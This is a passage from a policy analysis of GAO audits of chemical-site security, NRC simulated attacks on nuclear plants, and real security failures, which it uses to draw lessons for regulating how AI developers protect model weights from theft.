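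GAO also compared state records of ammonium nitrate sites in Texas and Alabama with reports to DHS. It found more sites holding the chemical than had reported, although some of them may have had no duty to report. Only 14 of the 50 states had answered DHS's request for lists of chemical sites by 2015, though GAO says 34 had supplied lists by June 2018.

These comparisons suggest that DHS was missing a fair number of sites but relatively few dangerous ones. The comparisons also took little work, because other agencies already held the lists. Officials should find it easier to identify developers covered by the AI laws, since there are so few such developers. But a company could still dispute how much computing power it had used, and other agencies might not have a record to check against.

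### Late measures and corrective orders

The 2015 and 2018 audits seem to contradict each other about whether sites did what they had promised. The 2015 audit found that 34 of 69 inspected sites (49%) were late with a planned measure, but the 2018 audit found only two corrective orders in 3,553 inspections.

The 2015 figure counts every site that GAO found, from reading the inspection reports, to be late with anything, while the 2018 figure counts formal orders. Nearly all of the 34 late sites must be among the 3,553 inspections, and DHS had issued no orders to any of them by May 2015. So at least dozens of inspections found missing measures without leading to an order. GAO blurred this distinction in 2018 when it wrote that less than 1% of inspections had led to a determination of non-compliance and then cited the two orders.

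DHS dealt with the 34 sites informally. Inspectors recommended enforcement against one site, but their superiors decided against it. The inspectors recommended a further inspection for that site and 12 others, and neither step for the remaining 21. The sites needed between three weeks and a year of extra time. Officials said they kept each inspection report open until the site had finished, and that cooperation produced better results than penalties did.

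GAO accepted that sites might need different amounts of time but objected that DHS had no written procedure for deciding how much to allow. The department's computer system also could not list late sites separately, so officials tracked each one through its own report. Officials said a site remained vulnerable until it had installed the missing measures. DHS agreed to write a procedure, and in February 2019 GAO was still considering whether the result was good enough.

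GAO's 2018 report does not give the number of inspections that found a late measure, so it does not show whether the rate fell from 49% to 5% or hardly changed between the two audits. Compliance may well have improved. By May 2018 there had been more inspections than the 2,466 sites with approved plans, so many visits were repeats, and sites would have had longer to finish their planned work. DHS also gave priority to high-tier sites and those with many planned measures, so the first 69 may have had more to install than most.

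The two orders give some idea of how serious problems had to be before DHS acted formally. One site's plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of a locked cage, but inspectors found neither. The plan, which DHS had approved, also listed no measures for monitoring restricted areas against theft. At the other site, inspectors could not confirm that the intrusion alarm worked, and a non-employee may have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check.

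The low number of orders could mean that sites fixed problems when asked, as officials said, or that sites learned they would not be penalised for lateness. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tracking how long sites went without promised security measures and whether the delays got shorter. Illinois auditors could report the same information about AI developers, although a developer that put a promised control in place eleven months late might still pass as substantially compliant.

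### How DHS scored security

In fiscal year 2013 DHS began publishing a percentage that was meant to express the value of CFATS. It covered sites in tiers 1 and 2:

(standards met by existing measures + standards with measures due that year) ÷ (18 × number of sites − standards that did not apply).

GAO found two faults in the top line. DHS counted a planned measure as installed once the date in the plan had passed, and did not correct the figure if an inspector later found that the measure was missing. It also counted measures that sites already had when they wrote their plans. Suppose 15 standards applied to a site. The site met 12 of them before CFATS existed and promised new measures for the other three by June. In July DHS would have counted all 15, even if the site had installed none of the new measures. The site would have met only 12, none of them because of CFATS.

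Officials defended counting the existing measures, arguing that some sites had probably improved their security because they knew the rules were coming. Leaving those measures out would have understated the law's effect, although including all of them overstated it. The problem with planned measures was easier to fix, and DHS later required officials to verify a measure before counting it.

GAO's 2018 report describes a different score, which DHS began work on in 2016. DHS sorted a site's security measures under five headings: detection, delay, response and mitigation, cyber security, and security management. It gave points for each answer in the site security plan (a metal fence might earn a different number from a vinyl one) and combined the five results into one score. DHS calculated the score when the site first submitted a plan and again after approval and inspection. The difference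 was supposed to show the improvement due to CFATS.

GAO objected that this did not measure vulnerability. In a made-up example that uses simple addition instead of the department's real weights, a warehouse scores 4 out of 10 under each of the five headings, for a total of 20. It then installs cameras and a stronger cage, which raise detection and delay to 8 each and the total to 28. Breaking in at night is now harder, but bribing a key-holder is as easy as before. If bribery was always the easiest route, the score has risen by 40% while the site is hardly any safer.

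Comparing a site's first plan with its approved one can also overstate improvement. If the first plan omits an existing camera and the site adds it after an inspector notices, the score goes up although nothing at the site has changed. GAO does not report how often this happened, but inspectors did help sites correct their plans, so some of the measured improvement probably came from better paperwork.

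DHS officials replied that they had designed the score to measure increases in security, not reductions in risk. GAO proposed that they set a baseline from the vulnerability assessment each site already wrote, then credit CFATS for each weakness that inspectors later confirmed the site had removed. This would have been an improvement because it would have tied each security measure to a weakness. But DHS already distrusted those assessments, so the baseline would have been unreliable unless inspectors checked it too.

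The department accepted the recommendation but warned that it might have to rewrite its rules and that the work could burden firms and officials. It also said its own score would indirectly show the effect on vulnerability. According to GAO, the department promised in September 2018 to introduce two new measures within a few months, which would track each site's progress and show an increase in security across all CFATS sites. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2020.

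An average rise in these scores is reasonable evidence that sites added or documented more security measures. It does not show whether, or by how much, the chance of a successful attack fell, because the scores do not depend on what an attacker would do. The average also does not show how the gains were distributed across sites, and a thief who needed only one source of the chemical could go to a site that had not improved.

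### Sites that reduced their chemicals

More than 3,000 sites left the high-risk tiers by cutting or changing their chemical holdings or processes, and these departures may be the better evidence of reduced risk. DHS tracked them in its internal operating plans, but GAO notes that DHS left them out of its annual performance report for 2013 to 2015 and reported the percentage of standards met instead.

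A chemical cannot be stolen from a site that no longer holds it, however skilled the thief. Officials can also verify a removal much more easily than they can judge how well a fence protects a site. When a site reported that it no longer held a listed chemical, DHS validated the removal. Of all the results in the audits, these removals come closest to a measured reduction in what attackers could take.

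The number overstates the programme's effect. The sites counted as "reduced" or "changed" include some that kept a smaller stock, which a thief could still take. Sites may also have moved the chemical to a supplier's warehouse or switched to more frequent deliveries, which would shift some of the risk to the roads. About 100 sites left the programme in 2011 because DHS corrected its model, not because they had changed anything. The audits followed the sites but not the chemicals, so they can't be used to estimate the net effect.

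### The 2020 audit of cyber security

By 2020, CFATS covered about 3,300 sites, and more of them were connecting their alarms, business systems and process controls. An intruder in those systems could release a chemical remotely or help someone steal it. GAO examined how well DHS inspected the sites' cybersecurity. It compared the department's guidance with newer standards, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, and compared the department's training with a list of good practices. It also observed inspections at two sites and interviewed five industry associations and two chemical companies.

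The guidance on meeting the performance standards dated from May 2009, and DHS had no process for reviewing it regularly. Sites could still have used newer defences, because the cyber standard required them only in general terms to deter cyber sabotage and prevent unauthorised access to critical systems. But old guidance weakens the main argument for flexible standards, which is that they can keep up with attackers when a fixed list cannot. If inspectors use examples from 2009 to help judge sites, those examples become a fixed list in practice, at least for sites with no expertise of their own.

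DHS trained its inspectors in cyber security, but GAO found that it did not fully follow three of the four practices GAO examined. DHS did not systematically record what training or skills each inspector had. It had no measure of whether training improved the programme's results, and no process for evaluating whether training improved the inspectors' skills. GAO did not test the inspectors, so they may have been competent, but DHS could not demonstrate it.

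DHS also could not say how many cyber specialists it needed, partly because it did not track how much each site relied on computers. When GAO asked for inspection reports from sites with different levels of reliance, officials had to pick them out by hand because their database could not sort them that way. GAO made six recommendations on the guidance, training and staff planning.

This audit is the most relevant of the series to model weights, which a thief would probably copy over a network. It found weaknesses at a regulator that was 13 years old and had long experience of inspecting fences and locks. The sites it regulated also had computers that were mostly simpler than an AI developer's. A new AI regulator would need inspectors who understand much more complicated systems, and would have to compete with the developers it inspects to hire them.

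### Why a good audit proves less than a bad one

None of the audits included a mock theft, which would have been needed to find out whether a thief could get past the finished defences. GAO measured how many sites DHS had found, how long approvals took, and whether sites installed what they had promised, all of which it could check through documents or observation.

Even if DHS had corrected everything GAO criticised, so that every site reported accurately, it approved every plan promptly, and every lock and camera was in place on time, officials would have known that the defences matched the plans. They would still not have known whether a guard would respond to an alarm at 3 a.m., whether two measures that each worked separately left a gap between them, or whether the people who wrote and approved the plan had thought of the route a real thief would choose.

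A failed audit is more conclusive than a passed one. A missing alarm provides no protection, and an inspector can report that it is missing without knowing how an attacker would behave. Audits are therefore useful even for security, because they can identify plans that sites have not carried out.

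## What simulated attacks on nuclear sites showed

The NRC stages attacks to find out whether a site's finished defences would stop an attacker. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary team attacks a working nuclear site while a shift of its guards tries to stop it. The team has the characteristics of the design basis threat, so the guards face the kind of attacker that the licensee planned for.

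### How an exercise works

The NRC tells the licensee about an inspection in advance. The licensee has to find two sets of guards, one to fight the mock battle and one to keep protecting the plant, as well as people to supervise the exercise. The inspection typically takes four weeks.

The first phase consists of briefings, walks around the site and tabletop drills on a model of it. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024, inspectors assess the number of defenders, their positions and their overall strategy. In the drills, they test that strategy against imagined attacks and discuss what the police and federal agencies would do.

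The inspectors then choose what the attackers will go after from the site's target sets. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at any weaknesses they have noticed. Real attackers would have to learn most of this from outside or from an insider, so in this respect the exercise may be harder for the defenders than a real attack.

In the second phase, the mock attackers carry out the scenarios. At a power plant, they try to reach a complete target set and pretend to destroy it. At two fuel facilities that hold Category I quantities of weapons-usable material, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, they may try to steal the material instead. The defenders know that an attack will come within a period of several hours, but not what form it will take, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional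 Research Service briefing.

Both sides in the simulated attacks carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits. In earlier exercises they aimed dummy guns at each other, and supervisors used the distance, the cover and the number of shots to decide who had hit whom. The lasers removed much of that guesswork, but the teams still only pretend to use explosives and break through barriers.

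The supervisors, called controllers, accompany the players and the guards on real duty. They keep live ammunition out of the exercise and rule on hits when the laser equipment fails or is unsuitable. In 2013 the NRC could not judge two exercises because the sites' controllers were badly trained or performed badly.

The NRC gives each exercise one of four ratings. In the earlier example of a reactor that needs one of its two cooling pumps, the exercise is effective if the guards follow the approved strategy and stop the attackers. It is marginal if the attackers destroy one pump before the guards save the other. If the attackers destroy both, the NRC would normally rate the exercise ineffective, meaning the site failed to show it can carry out its strategy effectively. An exercise is indeterminate if something distorted the result too much for inspectors to judge it.

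An exercise can also be indeterminate when the guards win. In one exercise in 2014, the guards stopped the attackers with the help of a responder whose position they had planned and practised, but the licensee had left that position out of its written strategy, so the NRC did not count the exercise as a success. The omission matters because the written strategy is what the licensee must maintain after the inspectors leave, and a position the guards keep only by habit could disappear when they change jobs.

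If the attackers destroy a complete target set and the NRC finds the strategy inadequate, the licensee must add temporary protection, such as extra patrols. It must normally do so before the inspectors leave, although the NRC may allow another 24 to 48 hours. The extra protection stays until the licensee has a permanent solution, and inspectors check that it works.

### From every eight years to every three

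The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. For the first decade it tested each plant only about once every eight years, while plant operators ran their own exercises annually and the NRC observed. Operators also assembled the attacking teams, often from their own guards, guards at other companies and police officers. The NRC's *Annual Status Report on the Results of the Security Inspection Program* for October 2004 to December 2005 acknowledges that the attackers' abilities varied as a result.

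After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises to avoid distracting guards during a high alert. It tried out a new version with tabletop drills at seven sites in 2002 and pilot exercises at 15 sites from February 2003, then introduced the full programme in November 2004. Under it, the NRC tests each site at least once every three years, and the licensee must run its own exercise at least once a year. Congress wrote the three-year requirement into law in 2005.

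The redesigned inspections usually included three exercises at first, but only two from 2014. In 2005 the Commission had told its staff to explore using the third as voluntary training, in which a plant that had comfortably won the first two could face a larger or better-armed team. Adding attackers until the defence fails would show whether a site that passes at the required level is far above it or only just meets it.

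### The results since 2004

Congress requires the NRC to report the results every year, in public and classified versions. The table gives figures for six reporting periods. The 2012 figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest come from the NRC's reports, including the one for 2023.

| Period | Inspections | Exercises | Defences that failed | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
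| Oct 2004 to Dec 2005 | 23 | Usually three per inspection | No total given | 3 |
| 2012 | 23 | Several per inspection | 1 | 23 |
| 2013 | 23 | Usually three per inspection | 1 | 24 |
| 2014 | 23 | Two per inspection | 1 | 22 |
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 0 | 10 |

For 2012 to 2014, a failure means an exercise in which the attackers simulated destroying or damaging a complete target set. For 2023 and 2024, it means an exercise that the NRC rated ineffective, which is a similar but not identical measure. From 2018 to 2024, the NRC rated between zero and two exercises a year as ineffective.

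A finding is a fault in how the licensee met a requirement or its own standards. Findings were much more common than failures. In 2014 inspectors recorded findings at 13 of the 23 inspections, and the attackers destroyed a complete target set at only one. Most findings are minor, and two of the 22 that year were above the lowest grade of significance.

Findings seem to have fallen since then, from about one per inspection between 2012 and 2014 to about one for every two or three inspections in 2023 and 2024. Better security could explain this, but so could the smaller number of exercises per inspection. In 2014 the NRC also changed how it graded exercise results, partly to give credit for strong overall performance. The public totals don't show how much each of these contributed, and they start too late to show whether plants did better under the new programme than in the 1990s.

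The NRC rated 34 of the 38 exercises in 2024 effective and the other four indeterminate. It recorded no failures, but the failure rate would have been 10.5% if all four indeterminate exercises had been defeats. Leaving them out of the rate is reasonable if the causes were unrelated to the quality of the defence, such as faulty equipment. It is less reasonable if confused guards or poorly trained controllers caused the unclear results, because a badly run site is more likely to have both.

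Very little of this evidence concerns theft, which is the closer comparison for AI model weights. Only three of the 106 inspections in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2023 and 2024 took place at the fuel facilities, where attackers might try to steal material. The others were at power plants, where the attackers aimed to commit sabotage. The exercises also simulate armed assaults, whereas a thief would probably copy weights over a network. The NRC inspects cyber security separately, and those inspections have produced more findings than any other kind since they became routine in 2022. They accounted for 94 of the 165 security findings at power plants in 2023 and 56 of the 121 in 2024.

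### What one failure in 23 can show

In 2014, one of the 23 inspections (4.3%) included the loss of a complete target set. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there were so few inspections, so the underlying rate could be much higher or lower.

The lower end is the failure rate, *p*, at which the chance of seeing at least one failure in 23 inspections would be only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)²³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.1%.

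The upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure would be only 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)²³ + 23*p*(1 − *p*)²² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 22%.

The result is therefore consistent with failure rates from about one in 900 inspections to more than one in five. Combining 2012, 2013 and 2014 gives three failures in 69 inspections, which narrows the interval to roughly 0.9% to 12%, but this assumes that the sites and the difficulty of the tests stayed much the same over the three years.

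These rates are per inspection, and each inspection in 2014 normally had two exercises. If there were 46 exercises, the failure rate per exercise was 2.2%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 12%. The formula treats each result as independent, although two exercises at the same plant share guards, barriers and a strategy. Four of the 23 inspections in 2014 were repeat visits, so the inspections are a poor random sample of the industry.

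Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate in exercises would not give the odds of failure in a real attack. Real attackers might be weaker than the NRC's team, or stronger than the design basis threat. They would probably not warn the guards, but they would not have had inspectors study the site for them beforehand. Some of these differences make the exercise easier for the defenders and others make it harder, so it is unclear whether the exercise rate is too high or too low.

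Real attackers also choose whether to attack. A group may call off an attack it expects to lose, but go ahead if it has found an unguarded route. The sites that are attacked could therefore fail much more often than the average site in the exercises. Better defences might also deter some attacks, an effect that exercises cannot measure.

The failures still show that approving a security plan does not guarantee that the defence will work. Every power plant in these exercises had a plan that the NRC had approved, and the guards knew roughly when the attackers were coming. The attackers nevertheless destroyed complete target sets in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

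### Disputes over how realistic the tests are

Advance notice gives a plant time to repair its sensors, rehearse its strategy and assign its best guards to the exercise. Guards who expect an attack may also detect it sooner and reach the attackers faster. An exercise on a known date cannot show what guards do on an ordinary night. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, some guards slept on duty.

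The NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections* (July 2014) explains that the agency gives notice to keep people safe and the plant guarded during the exercise. This is a good reason for some notice, since a surprise assault on a site full of guards with live ammunition could kill someone. But notice still biases the results, so a pass is best read as evidence of what the guards can do when prepared.

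The independence of the mock attackers is a separate problem. Since late 2004 the exercises have used a standing team of security officers from many plants, trained to NRC standards. The industry chose the security company Wackenhut to manage the team. Wackenhut also guarded many US nuclear plants, so it could gain by letting its own guards win. In September 2004 GAO told Congress that the choice raised questions about the team's independence, and noted that the Department of Energy had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier exercises. At the end of 2005, 73% of the team's members worked for Wackenhut.

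The NRC replied that it kept the attackers and the plant guards under separate management and barred attackers from exercises at their home plants. It also designs the exercises and evaluates the results itself, and its military advisers independently assess how well the attackers perform. By 2014 it had detected no conflict of interest. These measures make outright cheating harder, and a standing team is surely better than one drawn partly from the plant's own guards. But the measures do less to address the possibility that people who have spent their careers guarding nuclear plants will attack in the ways that nuclear guards expect.

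Critics also object that the design basis threat caps what the attackers may bring. Some contend that it leaves out major weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and that it is not based on the greatest credible threat. A staff proposal to give the attackers more capabilities failed in January 2009 when the commissioners split 2–2. The NRC holds that the threat should be the largest that a private guard force can reasonably defend against. The industry adds that police and federal forces would help with an attack too large for the plant's own guards. An exercise that tests only the plant's guards cannot show whether those forces would arrive in time.

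The NRC publishes totals but little about individual sites. It discloses whether a finding was of the lowest significance or higher, but not how much higher, and it withholds the details. The commissioners split 2–2 in January 2009 on a proposal to release more. Critics argue that the public needs more detail to have confidence in the plants' security. Supporters of the policy reply that terrorists could use that detail.

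Both sides have a point, but secrecy is easier to defend for a weakness that still exists than for one the licensee corrected years ago. The NRC could publish older results by type of failure, without naming sites, so outsiders could see whether guards usually lost because they detected the attackers too late or responded too slowly. Congress receives the classified report, so it can also examine individual results.

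### Handing the exercises to the plants

The NRC is giving up its leading role in these exercises. In May 2024 the Commission directed its staff to cut the number of NRC-run exercises per inspection from two to one and to look more closely at an exercise run by the licensee. In February 2026 the staff instead proposed one inspection every three years with two exercises, a new way of describing the outcomes, and an option for licensees to do more of the scenario writing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

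On 3 April 2026 the commissioners went further and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which licensees will run them and NRC staff will observe one, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. Before 2001 the NRC also relied heavily on watching licensees' own exercises, but it still ran one itself about every eight years.

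Edward Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists strongly objects to the change. In the Turkish news outlet Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, with the plant's managers and staff staging everything while the NRC only watches. He also thinks the change will make it harder to meet Congress's requirement to limit conflicts of interest.

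The NRC answers that the change reflects the strong security plants already have, and that it will still provide independent oversight. Under the revised process, licensees contribute more to the scenarios, but the NRC can still review and approve them. The agency also argues that conflicts of interest will matter much less because the exercises will focus on training instead of passing or failing.

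This last argument is partly right. A plant that cannot fail the test has less reason to make it easy, and its guards may learn more if they can make mistakes without consequences. But the regulator also loses a way to measure whether the defence works, because a training exercise can improve a good site without identifying a bad one. A manager who wants to avoid paying for new barriers also still has a reason to prefer mock attackers who do not expose the need for them.

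The loss is more serious now because the June 2026 proposal to drop many fixed requirements would leave the NRC more dependent on mock attacks. The NRC is also inspecting less. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that changes made in 2025 and 2026, together with those then proposed for security, reduce routine inspection hours at reactors by 38%. That figure covers both safety and security, so it does not show how much security inspection alone will shrink.

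### What a written plan could not reveal

A security plan can state that guards will reach a pump in four minutes and that a fence will delay attackers for three. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and confirm that the fence exists, but they cannot tell from the plan whether guards under fire would take the right route or whether attackers would get through the fence in one minute. A simulated attack replaces some of these estimates with observations, although a simulated breach of a barrier is only as realistic as the time the controllers allow for it.

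Licensees often changed their defences after exercises, even when they had won. Some added fences or locks because the attackers had been delayed less than planned. To get earlier warning, others put sensors, cameras or lights further from the plant or added guards. Licensees did not have to make these improvements after a successful exercise, but once they wrote them into the security plan, they had to keep them. The exercises therefore improved the plans, which is probably their most useful effect.

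Exercises also exposed mistakes in what licensees had chosen to protect. One of the three findings in the programme's first year was that a site had not identified its target sets properly. Guards at such a site could follow their plan perfectly and still leave vital equipment unprotected. A team looking for the easiest way to cause damage has more reason to notice this mistake than someone reviewing the plan on paper, though a careful reviewer might also have caught it.

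GAO's accounts of CFATS mention equipment checks and staff rehearsals, but no exercise against an opponent trying to win. The programme covered thousands of sites, many of them small, so a full mock assault at each would have been too expensive. A few unannounced attempts to buy or collect a chemical under false pretences would have cost much less and would have tested defences against the risk that put most sites in the programme.

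### The nearest test for model weights

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to these simulated attacks is a test in which an authorised outside team tries to reach the model's weights. The EU's code suggests this kind of test, but the three American state laws do not require one.

The developer could place a harmless marked file under the same protection as the weights, so that the team would not need to take a real model. The team would succeed if it copied the file out. The two sides would agree in advance which systems and people were off limits and who could stop the test. The assessors would record how far the team got, when the defenders noticed, and whether the defenders could have stopped the copy from leaving. As with the one-pump result at a reactor, a team caught after getting past several layers of protection would still have exposed weaknesses.

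Such a test avoids some of the problems at nuclear plants. A test over a network is unlikely to get anyone shot, so a developer could tell only a handful of managers and leave the rest of its security staff unaware. The test could last for months, more like a patient thief's attack. The developer could also repeat it after major changes, since a three-year cycle would be far too slow for a company that rebuilds its systems every few months.

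Simulated attacks on AI developers would still test only a limited threat. A team of three with two weeks could fail to breach a developer well below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level that should withstand ten experts for several months. No commercial team can imitate a top-priority state operation, and a lawful team cannot actually bribe or threaten employees. Assessors can partly make up for this by giving the team an ordinary employee's access at the start, to see how much damage an insider could do.

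There would also be few results. If six developers each took one test a year and none failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from zero to about 46%. A regulator would learn much more from a description of each route that worked than from a pass rate based on so few tests, especially if the developer had to close the route by a deadline and let the team try again.

The nuclear disputes suggest that, before the first test, a regulator should settle who hires the attack team, writes the scenarios and decides what counts as success. A developer that controls all three can pass by making the test easy. The NRC reduced this problem for two decades by writing the scenarios and judging the results itself, even while the industry supplied the attackers. An AI regulator without that expertise could at least choose the attack team and receive its full report directly.

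## Real security failures and who may read a security plan

Exercises test only the attacks their organisers think of, but real failures can reveal others. Official reports describe three failures that are relevant to mandated security plans: an explosion at a fertiliser depot that had never reported to DHS, guards asleep at a nuclear plant, and a break-in at the government system that stored chemical sites' security plans.

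### The depot that never reported

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). In May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives said that someone had started the fire deliberately.

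The company had not filed a Top-Screen. In 2012 it had reported 270 tons (540,000 pounds) of ammonium nitrate and 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia to the EPA and the state of Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. *Regulation of Fertilizers* concludes that DHS should have received a report too. The CFATS threshold for transportable ammonium nitrate fertiliser was 2,000 pounds. DHS had given farmers who used such chemicals more time to report, but not businesses that sold the chemicals.

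A Top-Screen might not have prevented the disaster. DHS said it might not have rated the site high-risk, and only high-risk sites had to write a security plan. Moreover, CFATS was meant to stop attackers, whereas the Chemical Safety Board focused on how the company stored its fertiliser, what firefighters knew about it, and how close to it the town had built. A high-risk rating could still have helped, because DHS generally expected such sites to rehearse an emergency plan with local responders.

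Self-reporting was the safeguard that failed, and DHS had done little to check whether sites had reported. *Statement for the Record* (Wulf, 2013), the programme director's testimony to Congress, describes several searches for unreported sites that began in 2008, including pilot projects with New York and New Jersey and a comparison with EPA data. These found only a few sites, and DHS dropped several of the searches to save staff time.

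After the explosion, DHS and the EPA gave their lists to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which matched them by name, address, location and owner. The laboratory finished the first round by June. West had filed a risk management plan with the EPA, so the same comparison should have revealed it years earlier. Wulf said the lists had been difficult to match because of differences in their data. He also warned that a budget cut proposed in the House would weaken the search for missing sites.

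The public learned of West's status partly because the company had ignored the rules and never entered the programme, which left DHS free to discuss it. DHS seldom discussed individual sites because, as the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013) pointed out, its regulations barred it from disclosing the status of those it regulated.

### The guards who woke each other

In March 2007 a former manager at Wackenhut, the company that guarded the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty. He said they napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer and woke one another to answer supervisors' radio checks. He suggested covert monitoring, including cameras in the guard towers and in the staging area where guards waited between duties. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon, the plant's owner, about the letter.

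The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reported that the NRC's regional office had referred the complaint to Exelon. The regional office withheld the letter and also left out two useful details, that guards were waking each other and that the staging area was worth watching. Exelon's investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards but never visited the staging area, and they could not substantiate the complaint. An NRC inspector doubted that supervisors' visits would catch anyone asleep in the towers but accepted Exelon's answer, and the NRC closed the file in August.

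Meanwhile, one of the guards had filmed his colleagues on four occasions between March and August. His video showed ten guards from a single team inattentive in the ready room, where guards were allowed to read, eat or relax but had to be ready to respond if called. Exelon had interviewed nobody from that team. The video confirmed that guards were inattentive on duty, but not that they slept in the towers.

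Exelon's precautions against guards sleeping on duty failed, though they looked sound on paper. The company made random radio checks, told guards to stand up and walk around every 15 minutes, and had supervisors visit each fixed post at least twice a shift. But colleagues woke sleeping guards to answer the radio checks, and supervisors could not look into the ready room unannounced because the door was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view.

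The NRC also missed an easy chance to check the complaint. On 30 April, the date of the letter referring it to Exelon, NRC inspectors began a routine security inspection at Peach Bottom, but they did not look into the complaint.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the regional office had violated agency guidance by referring complaints about Exelon's management to Exelon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this an inherent conflict of interest. NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) was less critical and expressed doubt that more questions would have changed the outcome. That doubt was reasonable, because guards still denied knowing about inattentive colleagues when NRC inspectors interviewed them after the video appeared, though hidden cameras would not have depended on the guards'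 honesty.

The Associated Press reported that Exelon dismissed Wackenhut. The NRC (2007) sent a security advisory to every reactor operator, and its resident inspectors began making random, unannounced visits to guard posts, including at night and on weekends. The agency's review also found that none of its inspection procedures included guidance on spotting inattentive guards.

### The break-in at the store of plans

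High-risk chemical sites filed their assessments and security plans through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). CISA lost the power to require new submissions when CFATS expired in July 2023, according to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. An attacker broke into CSAT six months later, while it still held data from the programme.

CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* confirms a fairly narrow intrusion. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, someone got into the system's Ivanti Connect Secure device, a remote-access gateway, and installed a webshell, a program for running commands and writing files remotely. The intruder used the webshell several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January, took the system offline and began investigating.

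The possible exposure was much wider. CISA warned that the intruder might have had access to:

- Top-Screens
- vulnerability assessments, which could include the location of security features
- security plans, which could include the types of locks, alarms and cyber defences and how the site had dealt with its weaknesses
- names, dates of birth and other details of people whom sites had submitted for terrorism checks
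- user accounts.

CISA found no sign that the intruder got past the gateway or copied any data. It had encrypted the submissions and stored the keys where someone with the intruder's kind of access could not get them. A mass theft of plans therefore seems unlikely. But investigators can find only the traces an intruder leaves, and the teams CISA lists all belonged to the agency or to DHS, so no outsider confirmed the finding.

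The gateway failed, but the encryption behind it seems to have held. Reporters revealed the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. Any site whose weaknesses were in those files would have wanted to know quickly, but CISA (2024) did not write to the sites until 20 June, almost five months after it discovered the break-in.

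CISA could not write to the people whose names sites had submitted for checks, because it had never had authority to collect their addresses. Instead, it asked their employers to tell them, and it offered the people affected 18 months of identity protection. Collecting less data limited what a thief could learn but made it harder to warn those people.

### From a single case to a rate

These cases show that a large fertiliser depot could stay outside CFATS for years, that guards could defeat a radio check, and that an intruder could reach the system holding the plans. They do not show how often such things happen, because each came to light through something unusual: an explosion, a guard with a camera, or an alert on a gateway. Case reports leave out depots that failed to file but never caught fire, and nights when every guard stayed awake.

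Officials can still learn from a single case what to count. After West, the comparison with EPA data led DHS to more than 1,000 other sites that should have reported, which a report on one depot could not have revealed. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) found that more than 1,300 sites in 47 states had told DHS that they held ammonium nitrate, but warned that reporting exemptions and other gaps still left the national total uncertain.

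CBS News reported that the NRC also substantiated complaints about sleeping Wackenhut guards at Turkey Point in Florida, where some guards acted as lookouts for the others. Peach Bottom and Turkey Point are too few plants to estimate how often guards sleep on duty, especially since both came to attention through complaints. The unannounced visits could provide an estimate if the NRC recorded how many it made and how often inspectors found someone asleep.

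Only the 2024 intrusion clearly involved an outside attacker trying to get past a security measure. West and Peach Bottom are better evidence about neglected duties than about how well a plan works against a determined thief.

### Two kinds of protected information

The information an intruder could have learned from CSAT was secret by law. CFATS submissions were Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), a category that covered Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, security plans and inspection records. To read them, a person generally had to complete DHS training, become an authorised user and have a need to know the particular information. Nobody could obtain them through a freedom-of-information request.

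Details of nuclear security plans, such as the layout of alarms and how guards would respond to an attack, are Safeguards Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. Readers need a reason to know the information and, with some exceptions for officials, must pass a background check that includes fingerprints and criminal records. They must lock the documents away when they are not in use, and unauthorised disclosure can bring civil or criminal penalties. The chemical rule was looser because it relied mainly on training, while the nuclear rule also requires background checks.

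Both categories protect the public by keeping a site's list of weaknesses from attackers, but they also keep it from people who might have noticed that the list was wrong or that the site had ignored it.

### What local emergency planners could not see

Firefighters need to know what is burning. A 1986 federal law already required sites to report many hazardous chemicals to local emergency planning committees, which include firefighters, health workers and local officials. But GAO found in 2018 that more than 200 of the chemicals on the CFATS list might fall outside this law, depending on state rules. It estimated that 32% of high-risk sites (plus or minus five percentage points) held at least one of them. One is aluminium powder, which gives off flammable gas when wet, so firefighters should use sand or a dry chemical instead of water.

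DHS had built an online portal that gave authorised users the names and quantities of chemicals at each high-risk site. GAO interviewed 15 local committees, whose areas contained 373 of these sites. Officials at 13 of the 15 had no access to the CFATS data in the portal, and seven did not know the portal existed. Eleven did not know which local sites were in the programme.

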